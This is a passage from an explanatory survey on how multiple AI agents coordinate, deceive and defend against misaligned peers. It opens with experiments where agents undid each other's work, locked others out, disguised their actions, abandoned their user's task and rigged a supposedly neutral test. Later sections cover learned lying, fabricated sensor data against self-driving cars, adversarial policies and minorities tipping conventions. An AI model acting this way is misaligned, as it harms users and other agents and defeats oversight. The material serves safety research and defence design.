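With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They undid each other's work, blocked each other's access and disguised what they were doing. A run could end in a truce that all three agents accepted, by force, or with all but one agent giving up. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, but most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

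The agents that made peace explained themselves in files and in notes attached to their changes. They described their conflicting instructions, apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a human to decide. Agents running the older models also shared a machine and could have left similar notes, so having somewhere to write was not enough. An agent also had to consider that the others might simply be following their own instructions.

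Some runs that ended in a truce still involved harm, because agents using Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview locked the others out before they made peace. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily better coordinated, and that they can take forceful action more quickly.

After the agents understood one another, they still had to choose a language, and each had an equal claim. In several Mythos 5 runs they agreed to test the three versions and keep the one that performed best, and the losers accepted the result. But the agent writing in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral and still favour Rust. Two of the three agents also gave up the task their user had set, a decision that a person would have made if the agents had asked.

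### A budget, a calendar and a group order

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied milder conflicts, in which several users each have an agent and the agents share a limited resource. It compared a single agent serving all the users to teams of agents with and without a message channel, across 77 scenarios and up to five models. All the agents in a team ran on the same model, so differences in language or training can't explain the teams' failures.

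In one environment, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. The table shows the value of the completed work as a share of the highest value possible.

| Model | One agent for everyone | Separate agents with messages | Separate agents without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

Messages raised the teams' results at least fourfold, but still left them at less than half of what a single agent achieved.

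In a clinic that had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar, messages made some teams perform worse. Opus 5 teams booked the urgent patient on time and found a new slot for the displaced patient in 81.0% of cases without messages and 69.5% with them. Agents without messages could still see the calendar, and they could read and write the clinic's shared patient notes, which probably partly substituted for messages.

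The most effective fix differed between environments.

| Environment | Main problem | Most effective fix |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Few agents acted, and none took charge of priorities | A leader told to rank jobs by value |
| Queue of code changes before a deadline | Agents merged changes in the wrong order | Telling every agent the order of priority |
| Clinic calendar | Agents offered alternatives instead of a booking today | Strict instructions to book |
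| Group meal or trip | Agents placed the order before reading their messages | Blocking the order until they had read them |

In the budget environment, agents became less active as teams grew. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Paliskara and colleagues added a leader that had no jobs of its own and told it to put the most valuable work first. Teams of four and eight then outperformed the single agent, though teams of sixteen did not.

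In the queue of code changes, an agreed order of priority seems to matter more than a leader. Teams of Opus 5 agents merged 81% of the possible value and teams of Sonnet 5 agents merged 78%, compared with 92% and 93% for a single agent. Both teams reached 97% when they had a leader, knew the order of priority and were told to drop the last change. Opus 5 teams did about as well without a leader if they knew the order. Sonnet 5 teams did too, if they were also told to drop the last change.

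In the clinic, agents often had the facts they needed but didn't act on them. When a patient's details arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams failed to book some urgent patients. In 57% of those failures, the agent handling the case already had all the relevant information when it took its last action. Paliskara and colleagues then told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, to act on information from any caller and to book before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% with Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% with Sonnet 5, well above the single agent's rate in both cases.

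Group orders give the clearest evidence on whether agents read their messages. In each scenario one user had a particular request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. In 94% to 99% of completed orders, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order. But the request was in that agent's context when it ordered in only 47% to 67% of cases. The order met the request 56% to 68% of the time when the message was in context, and 19% to 36% when it wasn't.

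Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with a check that stopped agents from ordering while they had unread messages. With the check, 73.1% of the failed Opus 5 orders and 62.3% of the failed Sonnet 5 orders succeeded. When rerun unchanged, 45.5% and 30.3% succeeded, so the check added about 28 and 32 percentage points. Letting only a leader place the order made almost no difference. The check works much like Dresner and Stone's junction, where a car may not enter until it receives confirmation.

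### A fishery with two ways of talking

If agents need an agreed way to use messages, changing only that agreement should change the outcome. *Intelligence is in the Interaction* (Chopra, 2026) describes such a test, based on a game about overfishing. Six identical agents fished the same waters for 35 rounds, each trying to catch as much as it could. The agents exchanged messages in both versions of the game. In the first, they shared their decisions and reasoning, and each had to work out for itself what the group would do next.

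The second version used the Ripple Effect Protocol, which Chopra helped to develop and advocates. Each agent shares its decision and states how it would change that decision if conditions changed. *Ripple Effect Protocol* (2025) calls these statements sensitivities and gives the example of a supply-chain agent that would order five fewer units if its supplier's capacity improved. Software running beside each agent combines the sensitivities of neighbouring agents into a few shared quantities, such as a target stock level, which guide the agent's next decision.

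| | Decisions and reasoning | Ripple Effect Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Fish left at the end | 29 | 701 |
| Fish caught | 3,454 | 4,480 |
| Total profit | $25,324 | $44,100 |

Both groups began by overfishing, and the stock fell from about 2,500 to below 200. In the first group, most agents eventually cut back, but at different times, so the stock never recovered. In the group with the protocol, agents cut back at about the same time and the stock recovered. It recovered again after they returned to overfishing.

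The size of the difference may be unreliable, because the comparison comes from an advocate of the protocol and gives one figure per outcome, with no range across runs. The result also doesn't show that sensitivities are better messages, since the protocol changed both what the agents told one another and how the software combined it. In a separate supply-chain test, *Ripple Effect Protocol* found that total cost was 9.2% lower when sensitivities were combined using written summaries than when they were combined using numbers.

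All six agents ran the same protocol from the start. A newcomer without it could probably read the others' sensitivities, which are in plain language, but would lack the software that turns them into a shared target. It might then cut back at the wrong time. Chopra notes that one agent that kept fishing hard during a fragile recovery could push the stock back towards collapse.

### Reading, believing and acting

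A message can protect a newcomer only if the other agents read it, believe it and have an agreed way to act on it. The group orders show how often agents fail to read messages. Anthropic tested whether agents believe each other by having four of them discuss a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option. Other facts, each known to only one agent, should have led the group to the better option, but only if that agent mentioned them and the others took them seriously.

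Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option in about 85% of runs, while groups using other Claude models did so in 17% to 36%, below the 50% expected by chance. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the facts were easy enough to weigh once they were in one place. But agents can't believe everything they hear, because some senders lie.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Jones, 2026) provides evidence on the third step. On tasks such as building software to detect sepsis, teams of agents behaved less safely than single agents. Letting them talk in a group chat or criticise one another's work didn't reliably close the gap. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the whole system was safe, and more likely to ignore problems or treat them as someone else's responsibility. Putting one agent in charge of safety did work, and so did having a coordinating agent publish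 a safety specification for the team. Both make it clear who should do what when a problem comes up.

A weakness at any step limits how far another agent can rely on a message. A driver at the crossing who announces "I will cross" still needs to be more than 90.9% sure that the other will wait. Suppose the other driver will enter unless he reads the message, believes it and knows to respond by waiting. If each step succeeds 97% of the time, independently of the others, all three succeed 91.3% of the time, which is just enough. At 95% each, all three succeed 85.7% of the time, so the driver who announced should wait.

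## When a misaligned agent can send messages

Agents that believe and act on one another's messages are safer among well-meaning partners, but they are also easier to deceive. A misaligned agent that can send messages can do harm in three ways.

- **False content.** A car that understated its length to Dresner and Stone's intersection manager would get too few tiles, and the manager might give the rest to another car.
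- **Inconsistent content.** If cars negotiate without a manager, one car can signal "after you" to the driver on its left and also to the driver on its right, and the two may then enter together.
- **Flooding or silence.** An agent can send so many messages that others can't get through, or send nothing when others are waiting for it.

At a junction where cars reserve their crossings through a manager, an agent that floods the channel with messages or stays silent mostly causes delay, because a car without a confirmation stays out, just as it does when a message is lost by accident. This default doesn't protect against false messages, because the other car still gets its confirmation and enters. Sending every request to one manager prevents an agent from telling different receivers different things, but only if the manager is honest.

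### A selfish agent on a shared channel

An agent can learn to lie without anyone training it to. Blumenkamp and Prorok showed this with simulated robots on a grid in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They first trained a cooperative team whose members sent learned messages to nearby teammates. They then replaced one member with an agent rewarded only for its own results, and trained it while the others' policies stayed fixed. Finally, they retrained the others.

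In two of the tasks, six agents explored a grid and scored points for reaching cells that no agent had visited. In the third, 16 agents each had to reach a goal, and only one agent could occupy a cell at a time. The table gives the average reward of the cooperative agents.

| Task | Before the selfish agent joins | It joins but can't send messages | It joins and sends messages | After the others retrain |
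|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring the whole grid | 67.1 | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| Exploring one side of a divided grid | 52.9 | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| Reaching goals | 29.1 | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |

The cooperative agents lost about a third of their reward in the exploring tasks and 69% in the goal task, mostly because of the messages. In the goal task, a selfish agent lowered the others' average by 20.2 points when it could send messages and by 1.1 when it couldn't. Teams trained without a channel had scored 63.2, 38.9 and 22.4 in the three tasks, more than the deceived teams in each. A channel can therefore be worse than none if an agent lies on it, although the teams without a channel also had no selfish member.

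To find out what the agents were sending, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained another network to reconstruct what each sender had observed from its message. This worked much better for the cooperative agents than for the selfish one, which was sending false reports. Lying increased the selfish agent's reward because the agents were competing for the same cells. When a barrier kept the selfish agent away from the others' cells, its messages did not affect any agent's reward.

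Retraining recovered between 71% and 90% of what the team had lost, and the selfish agent then scored less than the others. But to recover, the team had to practise with that agent while it lied. This practice takes only computing time in a simulator, but on a road it could mean learning from accidents. The team also adapted to just one agent, so the result doesn't show how the team would cope with a new liar.

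### Random messages at the traffic junction

*Unifying Agent Interaction and World Information for Multi-agent Coordination* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a cruder attack on the simulated traffic junction described earlier. In this version, each car knows its own route but can't see any other car, so it learns about traffic only from messages.

| Channel | Success |
|---|---|
| Normal | Nearly 100% |
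| Limited bandwidth (8 or 2 bits for each number, instead of 32) | About 10–30% lower |
| Attacked (random numbers in place of every message) | About 60% lower |

This attack corrupts the messages of all the cars at once. One lying car among ten would control only its own messages, but it could choose what they said. The 60% drop therefore measures how much the cars depend on the channel, and doesn't predict how much harm one misaligned car would do. Kontogiorgis and Bouroche found that noise hardly affected their cars, probably because adding it to the messages left some of the content intact.

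Lee and colleagues conclude that agents should use messages only in training and do without them afterwards. This would leave attackers no channel to attack, but their junction example supports the conclusion poorly, because cars that can't see each other need some other source of information. An attacker can also do more damage than random noise does. *Finding the Weakest Link* (2026) tested attackers who pick which messages to alter and found that this increased the damage, particularly in complex environments and against more robust ways of communicating.

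### False data in shared vehicle perception

Connected cars can share what their sensors detect, so one car can learn about another hidden behind a lorry. Messages help most in this situation, but they also let a dishonest participant change what other cars perceive. Zhang, Jin and colleagues simulated groups of three to five connected cars in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2023). One car in each group sent false data, either to make a nonexistent car appear in another car's view or to make a real one disappear.

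When the cars shared raw or partly processed sensor data, at least 86% of the attempts worked. When they shared only finished lists of detected objects, adding a false car almost always worked. Removing a real one almost never did, because leaving it off one list didn't cancel its entry on an honest car's list.

The researchers also recorded sensor data from three real cars on a test site and used it to emulate driving with Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software. In one scenario, Apollo stopped for a car that didn't exist. In another, the false data hid a real car until too late, and Apollo merged into its path and reported a collision. Standard message protections didn't help, because the attacker was a legitimate participant and changed the data before its own system secured the message.

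Zhang and colleagues propose a defence in which each car shares a map of the ground it sees as free, occupied or unknown. If one car's map shows free ground where another car's data contains a vehicle, at least one of them is wrong. They report that this check detected 91.5% of attacks with a false positive rate of about 3%, although their breakdown by type of attack gives 81% to 84%. The check works only if an honest car can see the spot. In the simulation, honest cars' maps covered 99.9% of the area within 10 metres of the victim and 95.6% within 30 metres, but coverage would be lower on a road with few connected cars.

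Smaller lies are harder to catch. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) studies false data that makes a real car appear up to half a metre from its true position. Each error is too small to set off an alarm, but together they can make the car seem to be changing lanes. In a driving simulator, such data caused needless braking in 75% of scenarios. Data that made an approaching car seem to move away raised the risk of a collision in 40%.

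Earlier defences caught fewer than 13% of these attacks. One gives each sender a trust score based on all the data it shares, and the score changed by less than 0.02 on average because the lie affected under 0.04% of the data. A new check that looks only at the objects most relevant to the car's next move caught 58% to 84%, with a false positive rate of 5%. That rate may be too high to act on, because if it applied to each check, a car running ten checks a second would get a false alarm every two seconds on average.

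### Three generals and a traitor

The two generals in the coordinated attack problem trust each other but can't rely on their messengers. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) makes the messengers reliable but allows some generals to be traitors. A commander orders his lieutenants to attack or retreat, and the lieutenants can then tell each other what order they received. All loyal lieutenants must do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal, they must do what he ordered.

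With unsigned messages, a commander and two lieutenants can't guarantee this if one of the three may be a traitor. The table shows two situations that lieutenant A can't tell apart.

| | Lieutenant B is the traitor | The commander is the traitor |
|---|---|---|
| Commander's order to A | Attack | Attack |
| Commander's order to B | Attack | Retreat |
| What B tells A the order was | Retreat (a lie) | Retreat (the truth) |

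A hears "attack" from the commander and "retreat" from B, whether the traitor is B or the commander. If B is the traitor, A has to attack, because a loyal commander ordered it. A can't tell the two cases apart, so he also attacks when the commander is the traitor. By the same reasoning, B has to obey any order to retreat, whatever A tells him. So when a traitorous commander orders A to attack and B to retreat, A attacks and B retreats, although both are loyal.

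Adding a third lieutenant solves the problem. Each lieutenant passes on the order he received, then follows the majority of the three versions he has. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true versions and follows those. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants are loyal and have the same three versions, so they make the same decision.

In general, agreement despite *f* traitors takes more than 3*f* generals, so the minimum is four generals for one traitor, seven for two and ten for three. The proof builds on the fact that three generals cannot cope with one traitor among them. For example, if six generals could cope with two traitors, three could cope with one by each playing the parts of two of the six. The method also needs *f* + 1 rounds of messages, and the last round alone takes up to 6 messages with four generals, 120 with seven and 3,024 with ten.

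Signatures relax the limit. If nobody can forge or alter a signed order, B can show A the commander's signed order to retreat. A then has two conflicting orders signed by the commander, so he knows the commander is the traitor. Lamport and colleagues prove that with signatures, loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are. They still need a convention for conflicting orders, such as always retreating, because otherwise they could detect the traitor and still act differently from each other.

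A traitor may also send nothing. The lieutenants handle this by waiting for a fixed time and then retreating, which works only if they know the longest time a message can take and their clocks roughly agree. Flooding the system with messages can delay honest ones past the deadline. Limiting how much each agent may send would help if one agent can't pose as several. The agents in Anthropic's job queue experiment flooded the system just to get their own jobs through, so a hostile agent could probably do the same easily on purpose.

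Neither agreement nor a signature makes a message true. Lamport and colleagues point out that a faulty sensor may supply a meaningless value, and that their method ensures only that every processor uses the same value. Similarly, a car that can see a pedestrian could broadcast a false message that the road is clear, and every receiver would get the same version with a valid signature.

### Language models that have to agree

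The theorem assumes that loyal generals follow the procedure exactly, but language models often don't. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) asked 15 honest copies of a small model to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50. Other copies were instructed to prevent agreement by proposing very high or very low numbers. In theory, 15 honest agents can agree despite up to seven traitors.

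| Traitors | Runs ending in agreement, no filter | Runs ending in agreement, with filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 of 10 | Not applicable |
| 2 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 4 | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The filter is a few lines of ordinary code. If there may be two traitors, it removes the two highest and two lowest numbers from the list before each honest agent sees it. It doesn't need an exact count of the traitors. When it was set to guard against six, it produced agreement in every run with zero, two or four traitors.

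With only ten runs for each figure, the difference between two and four traitors means little, but the filter's effect is clear. The test was easy, though, because the traitors proposed extreme numbers, which the filter is built to remove. Anand and Pappas note that a cleverer traitor could propose numbers within the honest agents' range. The traitors also sent the same number to everyone, so the experiment didn't test inconsistent content. Software can sort numbers from low to high, but it has no obvious way to sort plans or arguments.

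In a similar test with a larger model, *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) found that malicious agents mostly prevented agreement and rarely steered the group to a corrupted value. The harm depends on what the agents do when they fail to agree. For example, cars that stop and wait would lose time, while members of a group that must act together could end up acting separately.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that the classical guarantees don't apply to language models, partly because they assume a fixed, known number of bad agents. This objection is serious because agents that run on the same model may all fall for the same trick, so the number of bad agents could jump from none to nearly all. The survey also objects that language models behave unpredictably. This matters more for honest agents, which may fail to carry out the procedure,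 than for bad agents, since the theorem already allows them to do anything.

### One liar and one honest witness

A receiver can sometimes identify a liar by comparing reports. Anthropic tested this with an agent that made 10 to 15 decisions in each run, such as which route to take, using only reports from four scripted scouts. Each scout reported on part of the situation, and their reports partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The agent had no warning that any scout might be unreliable.

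Accuracy in choosing routes fell as the liar lied more often. Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85, while the Sonnet models fell to 0.62, so they made about two and a half times as many mistakes. Anthropic also scored a simple rule that ignores a scout once two others have contradicted it, so a system without much intelligence can use overlapping reports to expose a liar. But the liar in this test followed a script, and a real one could adapt by lying only about things that no other scout can see, or by staying honest until a lie would do the most damage.

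Making agents more suspicious of everyone would cause a different failure. In the hidden-information test described earlier, groups of agents usually chose the worse option with most Claude models, even though their members together had the facts that pointed to the better one. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) compares such groups with a single agent that has all the facts, to separate errors caused by poor discussion from those caused by poor reasoning.

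These failures also have causes other than disbelief. Anthropic compares them to those of human groups, in which people may not mention a fact that only they know, or may stop pressing it once a consensus has formed. *Consilience* (2026) cites a review of human experiments, which found that groups spent much more of their discussion on facts that everyone already knew. More distrust would make this worse, because even a member who spoke up would be less likely to change anyone's mind.

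A lone liar and a lone honest witness can look the same to the rest of the group, because both contradict what everyone else believes. The stakes can help an agent decide whether to act on a message. With the payoffs of the crossing game, a driver should heed a warning that another car is about to enter if there is more than a 1/11 chance that it is true, but he should act on a message that the way is clear only if there is more than a 10/11 chance that it is true.

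Drivers should therefore accept warnings on weak evidence but require strong evidence for reassurance. This protects them from a liar who wants to cause a crash, but not from one who wants to hold up traffic, since a barely credible warning is enough to stop them. The false cars that made Apollo stop had this effect. The rule also assumes that waiting is safe, but a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind.

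### What the defences assume and cost

The shared maps of free ground added about 10 kilobytes of data each, and cross-checking them took 92 milliseconds in total, which is fast enough for driving. The more serious limitation is that cross-checking requires at least one other honest agent that can see the same thing, but messages are most valuable when only one agent can see something.

Another approach limits how much a few bad messages can affect a decision, without trying to identify them. In *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022) do this by having the receiver decide many times, each time using only some of its messages. Suppose there are nine agents, so each receives eight messages, up to two of which may be false.

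1. The receiver forms every possible pair of messages, 28 in all.
2. It works out what it would do if it had only that pair.
3. If it is choosing from a list of actions, it takes the one that the most pairs support. If it is setting a quantity such as speed, it takes the median.

The six honest messages form 15 of the 28 pairs, which is more than half, so the median speed must lie within the range of speeds from the honest pairs, whatever the two false messages contain. For a choice from a list, the guarantee holds if the winning action has at least 14 votes, because false messages can influence only 13. With three false messages, only 10 of the pairs are honest, and the guarantee for the median fails. Using one message at a time would restore it, since five of the eight are honest, but the receiver could not combine what two agents had seen.

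In two simulated tasks, agents with this defence earned about as much reward with one or two attackers as with none. Agents without it sometimes did worse than agents that had no communication channel. Training agents against attackers didn't make them more robust.

The guarantee holds whatever the false messages contain, but only if the honest messages overlap enough to suggest similar actions. If some pairs of honest messages suggest steering left around an obstacle and others suggest steering right, the range between them includes driving straight into it. The method can also override a correct warning. Suppose all eight senders are honest but only one can see a hidden car. That sender's warning appears in 7 of the 28 pairs, and the other 21 lead to a majority for going. The guarantee still counts going as a good action because pairs of honest messages support it.

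Other methods train a network to detect false messages and sometimes repair them. According to *Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (2026), these defences typically add stages of communication, which makes the agents more expensive to train and run.

Reputation systems give more weight to agents whose past messages proved accurate. This assumes that agents keep the same identity, that they meet often enough to build up a record, and that someone eventually finds out what was true. Records also build slowly, so a scout that lies in one report out of ten has a 35% chance of telling no lies in its first ten. Asking agents how confident they are is an alternative, but *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) points out that this relies on malicious agents to report their confidence honestly. In that paper's method, the receiver judges each answer.

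Reputation also deters lying only if the liar has something to lose. Anthropic notes that agents currently have no reputation to protect and no colleagues who remember them. If new identities are easy to get, an agent caught lying can return under another name or use several names at once. Ten agents exchanging unsigned messages can cope with three traitors, but not with one operator who controls four of the ten. Making identities hard to get, or ignoring agents without a record, would reduce this risk but would also shut out well-meaning newcomers.

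## When a misaligned agent exploits or changes a convention

Closing the communication channel stops an agent from lying, but it can still do harm. In Blumenkamp and Prorok's experiment, a selfish agent that couldn't send messages did 5% to 40% as much damage as when it could, depending on the task. An agent can also watch how the others behave and exploit it, or join with agents like itself to replace the group's convention.

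### When pushing in pays

Suppose every driver in a town gives way to the right, except for one bully who never gives way. When the bully comes from the right, he has priority and goes first. When he comes from the left, the other driver has priority, and as with any entry in the crossing game, he gains by pushing in only if the chance *y* that she gives way is above 10/11. If the other drivers follow the rule to the letter, he has a reason to give way, because the driver with priority enters and they crash. He gains only if drivers with priority brake for anyone in their path.

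The threshold also depends on how much the bully loses in a crash.

| Bully's loss in a crash | Pushing in pays if the chance that others give way is above |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99.0% |
| 10 | 90.9% |
| 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.1 | 9.1% |

A driver with little to lose gains by pushing in even if others rarely yield. The careless cars in the Tartu study, which were involved in many of its collisions, are an example.

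Designers usually program driverless cars to yield to any pedestrian, which puts *y* close to 1. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, describe the result as the freezing robot problem: people learn that they can always step out in front of the car, so it hardly moves. They study a remedy in which the car usually yields, but not always. In the crossing game, a driver with priority would have to hold her course in more than 1 in 11 meetings with the bully to deter him. If a crash means losing 100 points, the threshold falls to 1 in 101. Until the bully learns, holding her course that often would lose her an average of 0.91 points per meeting in the first case and 0.99 in the second, about as much as she would gain from a free crossing.

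A milder penalty would make the threat less harmful to carry out. Soni and Fox suggest that a car can deter pedestrians by coming uncomfortably close to them without hitting anyone. They tested a real vehicle, limited to 0.2 metres per second, with 27 people who each crossed its path 20 times. As the car and a pedestrian approached each other, the car became more likely to slow down, but never certain to. Pedestrians went first in 57% of the conflicts. Their choices fitted a model in which failing to yield in time was only as bad for them as a three-second delay, so they may have been protecting their personal space rather than avoiding injury.

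The experiment doesn't show that the threat prevents exploitation, because it had no comparison with a car that always yields. The 57% also means little by itself, since the experimenter moved the car's starting point closer whenever a pedestrian won. But the safety passenger had to make an emergency stop three times, and the pedestrians involved said afterwards that they had been testing him on purpose. They said they would have been less aggressive without that safety feature.

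In an online experiment described in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), people also bullied a simulated self-driving car out of its right of way. They bullied it again significantly less often when the car adapted its driving to punish them. How such punishment would work alongside a real car's safety features remains an open question.

### Opponents trained to beat one policy

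Unlike a bully, which exploits a habit everyone knows about, a trained opponent can find weaknesses that nobody knew existed. Researchers call its behaviour an adversarial policy. The attacker practises against a victim whose policy stays fixed, and learns to make the victim fail without touching its software, sensors or messages.

The best-known target of this kind of exploitation is KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any person and learned mainly by playing against itself. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents that won more than 97% of their games against it. These opponents won by luring KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out unaided.

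Defending against it has proved difficult. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences: training the program on hand-built examples of the attack, training it against one new attacker after another, and changing its network design. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same attack.

These Go results show that a program can become superhuman by playing against copies of itself without ever encountering the situations in which it fails. Go is a contest, so the results don't measure how safe agents are when they share a road, but driving networks that learn through self-play could have similar gaps. An attacker with a copy of the software could search for them in a simulator at no risk to himself.

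The attacker in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for the moments when a single bad choice by the victim would most change the outcome. An attacker that misbehaves only at those moments could look normal the rest of the time, making it hard to spot. However, this attacker can see everything the victim sees, and the victim never changes its policy, whereas a carmaker could update its software after an attack.

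Attacks on cooperative teams are harder to interpret. An earlier study reported that a minority of attackers swayed the majority, but *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that the team may have failed simply because it had lost allies. Replacing the attackers with teammates that do nothing would distinguish the two explanations.

### How a minority can tip a convention

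Bullies need the others to keep following the convention. A committed minority, a group of agents that always follow a different convention, can instead get everyone to abandon it. This can work with less than half the group. An agent does best to follow whichever convention most of its partners use, but it knows only the partners it has met, and a short run of meetings can mislead it about what most of them do.

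Suppose each ordinary agent adopts whichever of two rules most of its last five partners used. If 25% of all agents are committed to the new rule, about 10% of ordinary agents will happen to have met at least three of them in five meetings, and will switch. The share following the new rule is then 33%, which causes more agents to switch, and it rises to 40%, 49%, 61%, 78% and 94%. If only 10% are committed, fewer than 1% of ordinary agents switch at first, and the share following the new rule stops at 11%. The tipping point in this example is a committed share between 16% and 17%.

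Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested the idea on 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, randomly paired participants each chose a name for a pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost some if they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who always used a different one.

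In the five groups where the confederates made up less than 25%, an average of only 6% of the others were using the new name at the end. In the five where they made up 25% to 31%, between 72% and 100% of the others adopted it. In one case, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success. Centola and colleagues don't expect the threshold to be 25% everywhere. Their model predicts a higher threshold if people remember more of their past meetings, and a slightly higher one if people are attached to the old convention.

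### Tipping points in language models

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes a similar game played by copies of a language model. In each meeting, two agents each chose a letter, gaining 100 points if the letters matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent's instructions listed its most recent meetings (usually five) but didn't mention that it belonged to a larger group.

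When no agents were committed to either letter, populations of every model settled on M more often than Q, although individual agents showed no clear preference at the start. The researchers then gave every agent a history in which everyone had chosen the same letter, and introduced committed agents that always chose the other. The table shows how many committed agents it took to switch the whole population to their letter.

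| Model | Population | To overturn M, the favoured letter | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Only Claude's thresholds are close to the 25% found in people. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any committed agents, while Llama 2 populations kept M until committed agents made up two-thirds of the group. Each result comes from ten runs, or three for Llama 3. The comparison with people is also rough, because Centola and colleagues counted a convention as overturned when more than half of the other participants had switched, while the language models had to reach almost complete agreement.

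Other models vary just as much. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested small open models in groups of 24 agents with ten possible names. A minority of 20% was enough to overturn the convention in two models, 30% in two more and 40% in another three. In two other models, the convention survived a 40% minority, the largest tested, and two never formed a convention. Changing the prompt to describe each agent's persona in a table instead of a sentence cut the share of Phi-3 groups that formed a convention from 90% to zero.

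The threshold also depends on where the committed agents are in the network. In the experiments so far, any agent could meet any other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) simulated 10,000 agents on a network where about half had only four or five contacts and a few had up to 100, with choices based on probabilities measured earlier in four language models. The median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3% when they had the most contacts, 16% when their positions were random, and 35% when they had the fewest contacts. An attacker may therefore need to take over very few agents if they are the ones that hand out work to the rest.

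The share of agents needed to change a convention can depend on which alternative they promote. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured this share for every pair in a set of eight words. In populations of a DeepSeek model, 3% of agents could replace one word with another, but the reverse change took more than 63%. An indirect change sometimes needed fewer agents. In one simulated population of a Qwen model, a direct change needed 17% of agents, but 14% was enough if they first promoted a third word and then switched to their target. If they switched too late, the third word took over instead. Such opportunities existed for fewer than one in five changes.

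### What the naming games leave out

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may be reproducing a known result because their training data described naming games. The *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) accepts that this is a concern for some experiments but maintains that populations of models can still show dynamics of their own. Flint Ashery and colleagues had obtained much the same behaviour with reworded prompts and random strings as names, which supports that view. For safety, the reason a population flipped in a test matters mainly because the thresholds may not carry over to a warehouse or a codebase if the models were reproducing a known result.

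A larger gap is that the games have no accidents. Both names are worth the same, a mismatch loses a few points, and nobody can decline to play, whereas a driver at a crossing can always wait. Suppose a driver gets 1 for crossing safely, −10 for a crash and 0 for waiting, and that 10% of drivers in a town that gives way to the right are committed to giving way to the left. A driver with priority who enters the crossing faces a 10% chance that the other car enters too. Her expected payoff is 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1, so she does better to wait. The town's rule therefore becomes too dangerous to use once slightly more than 1 in 11 drivers are committed to the new rule, although the new rule would not be the better of the two until half of all drivers followed it. A small minority may find it much easier to break a road convention than to replace it, which would leave traffic with long delays and no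 working rule.

Committed agents would also find it harder to change a convention on the road, because each crash damages their own car. In the naming games they lose nothing that affects their behaviour, and the other agents can't recognise, avoid or punish them. Each population in those games ran on a single model, whereas a real group may mix models with different thresholds. Its operators can also restore the old convention by changing the agents' instructions.

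### A following distance that doesn't rely on good will

Designers can also choose rules that protect an agent when others break theirs. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed such rules in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Their system, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), expresses five principles mathematically.

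- Don't hit a car from behind.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Don't insist on your right of way if another driver fails to give it.
- Take care where you can't see far.
- Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

The clearest example is the minimum distance to the car in front:

*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)² / 2*b* − *w*² / 2*B*,

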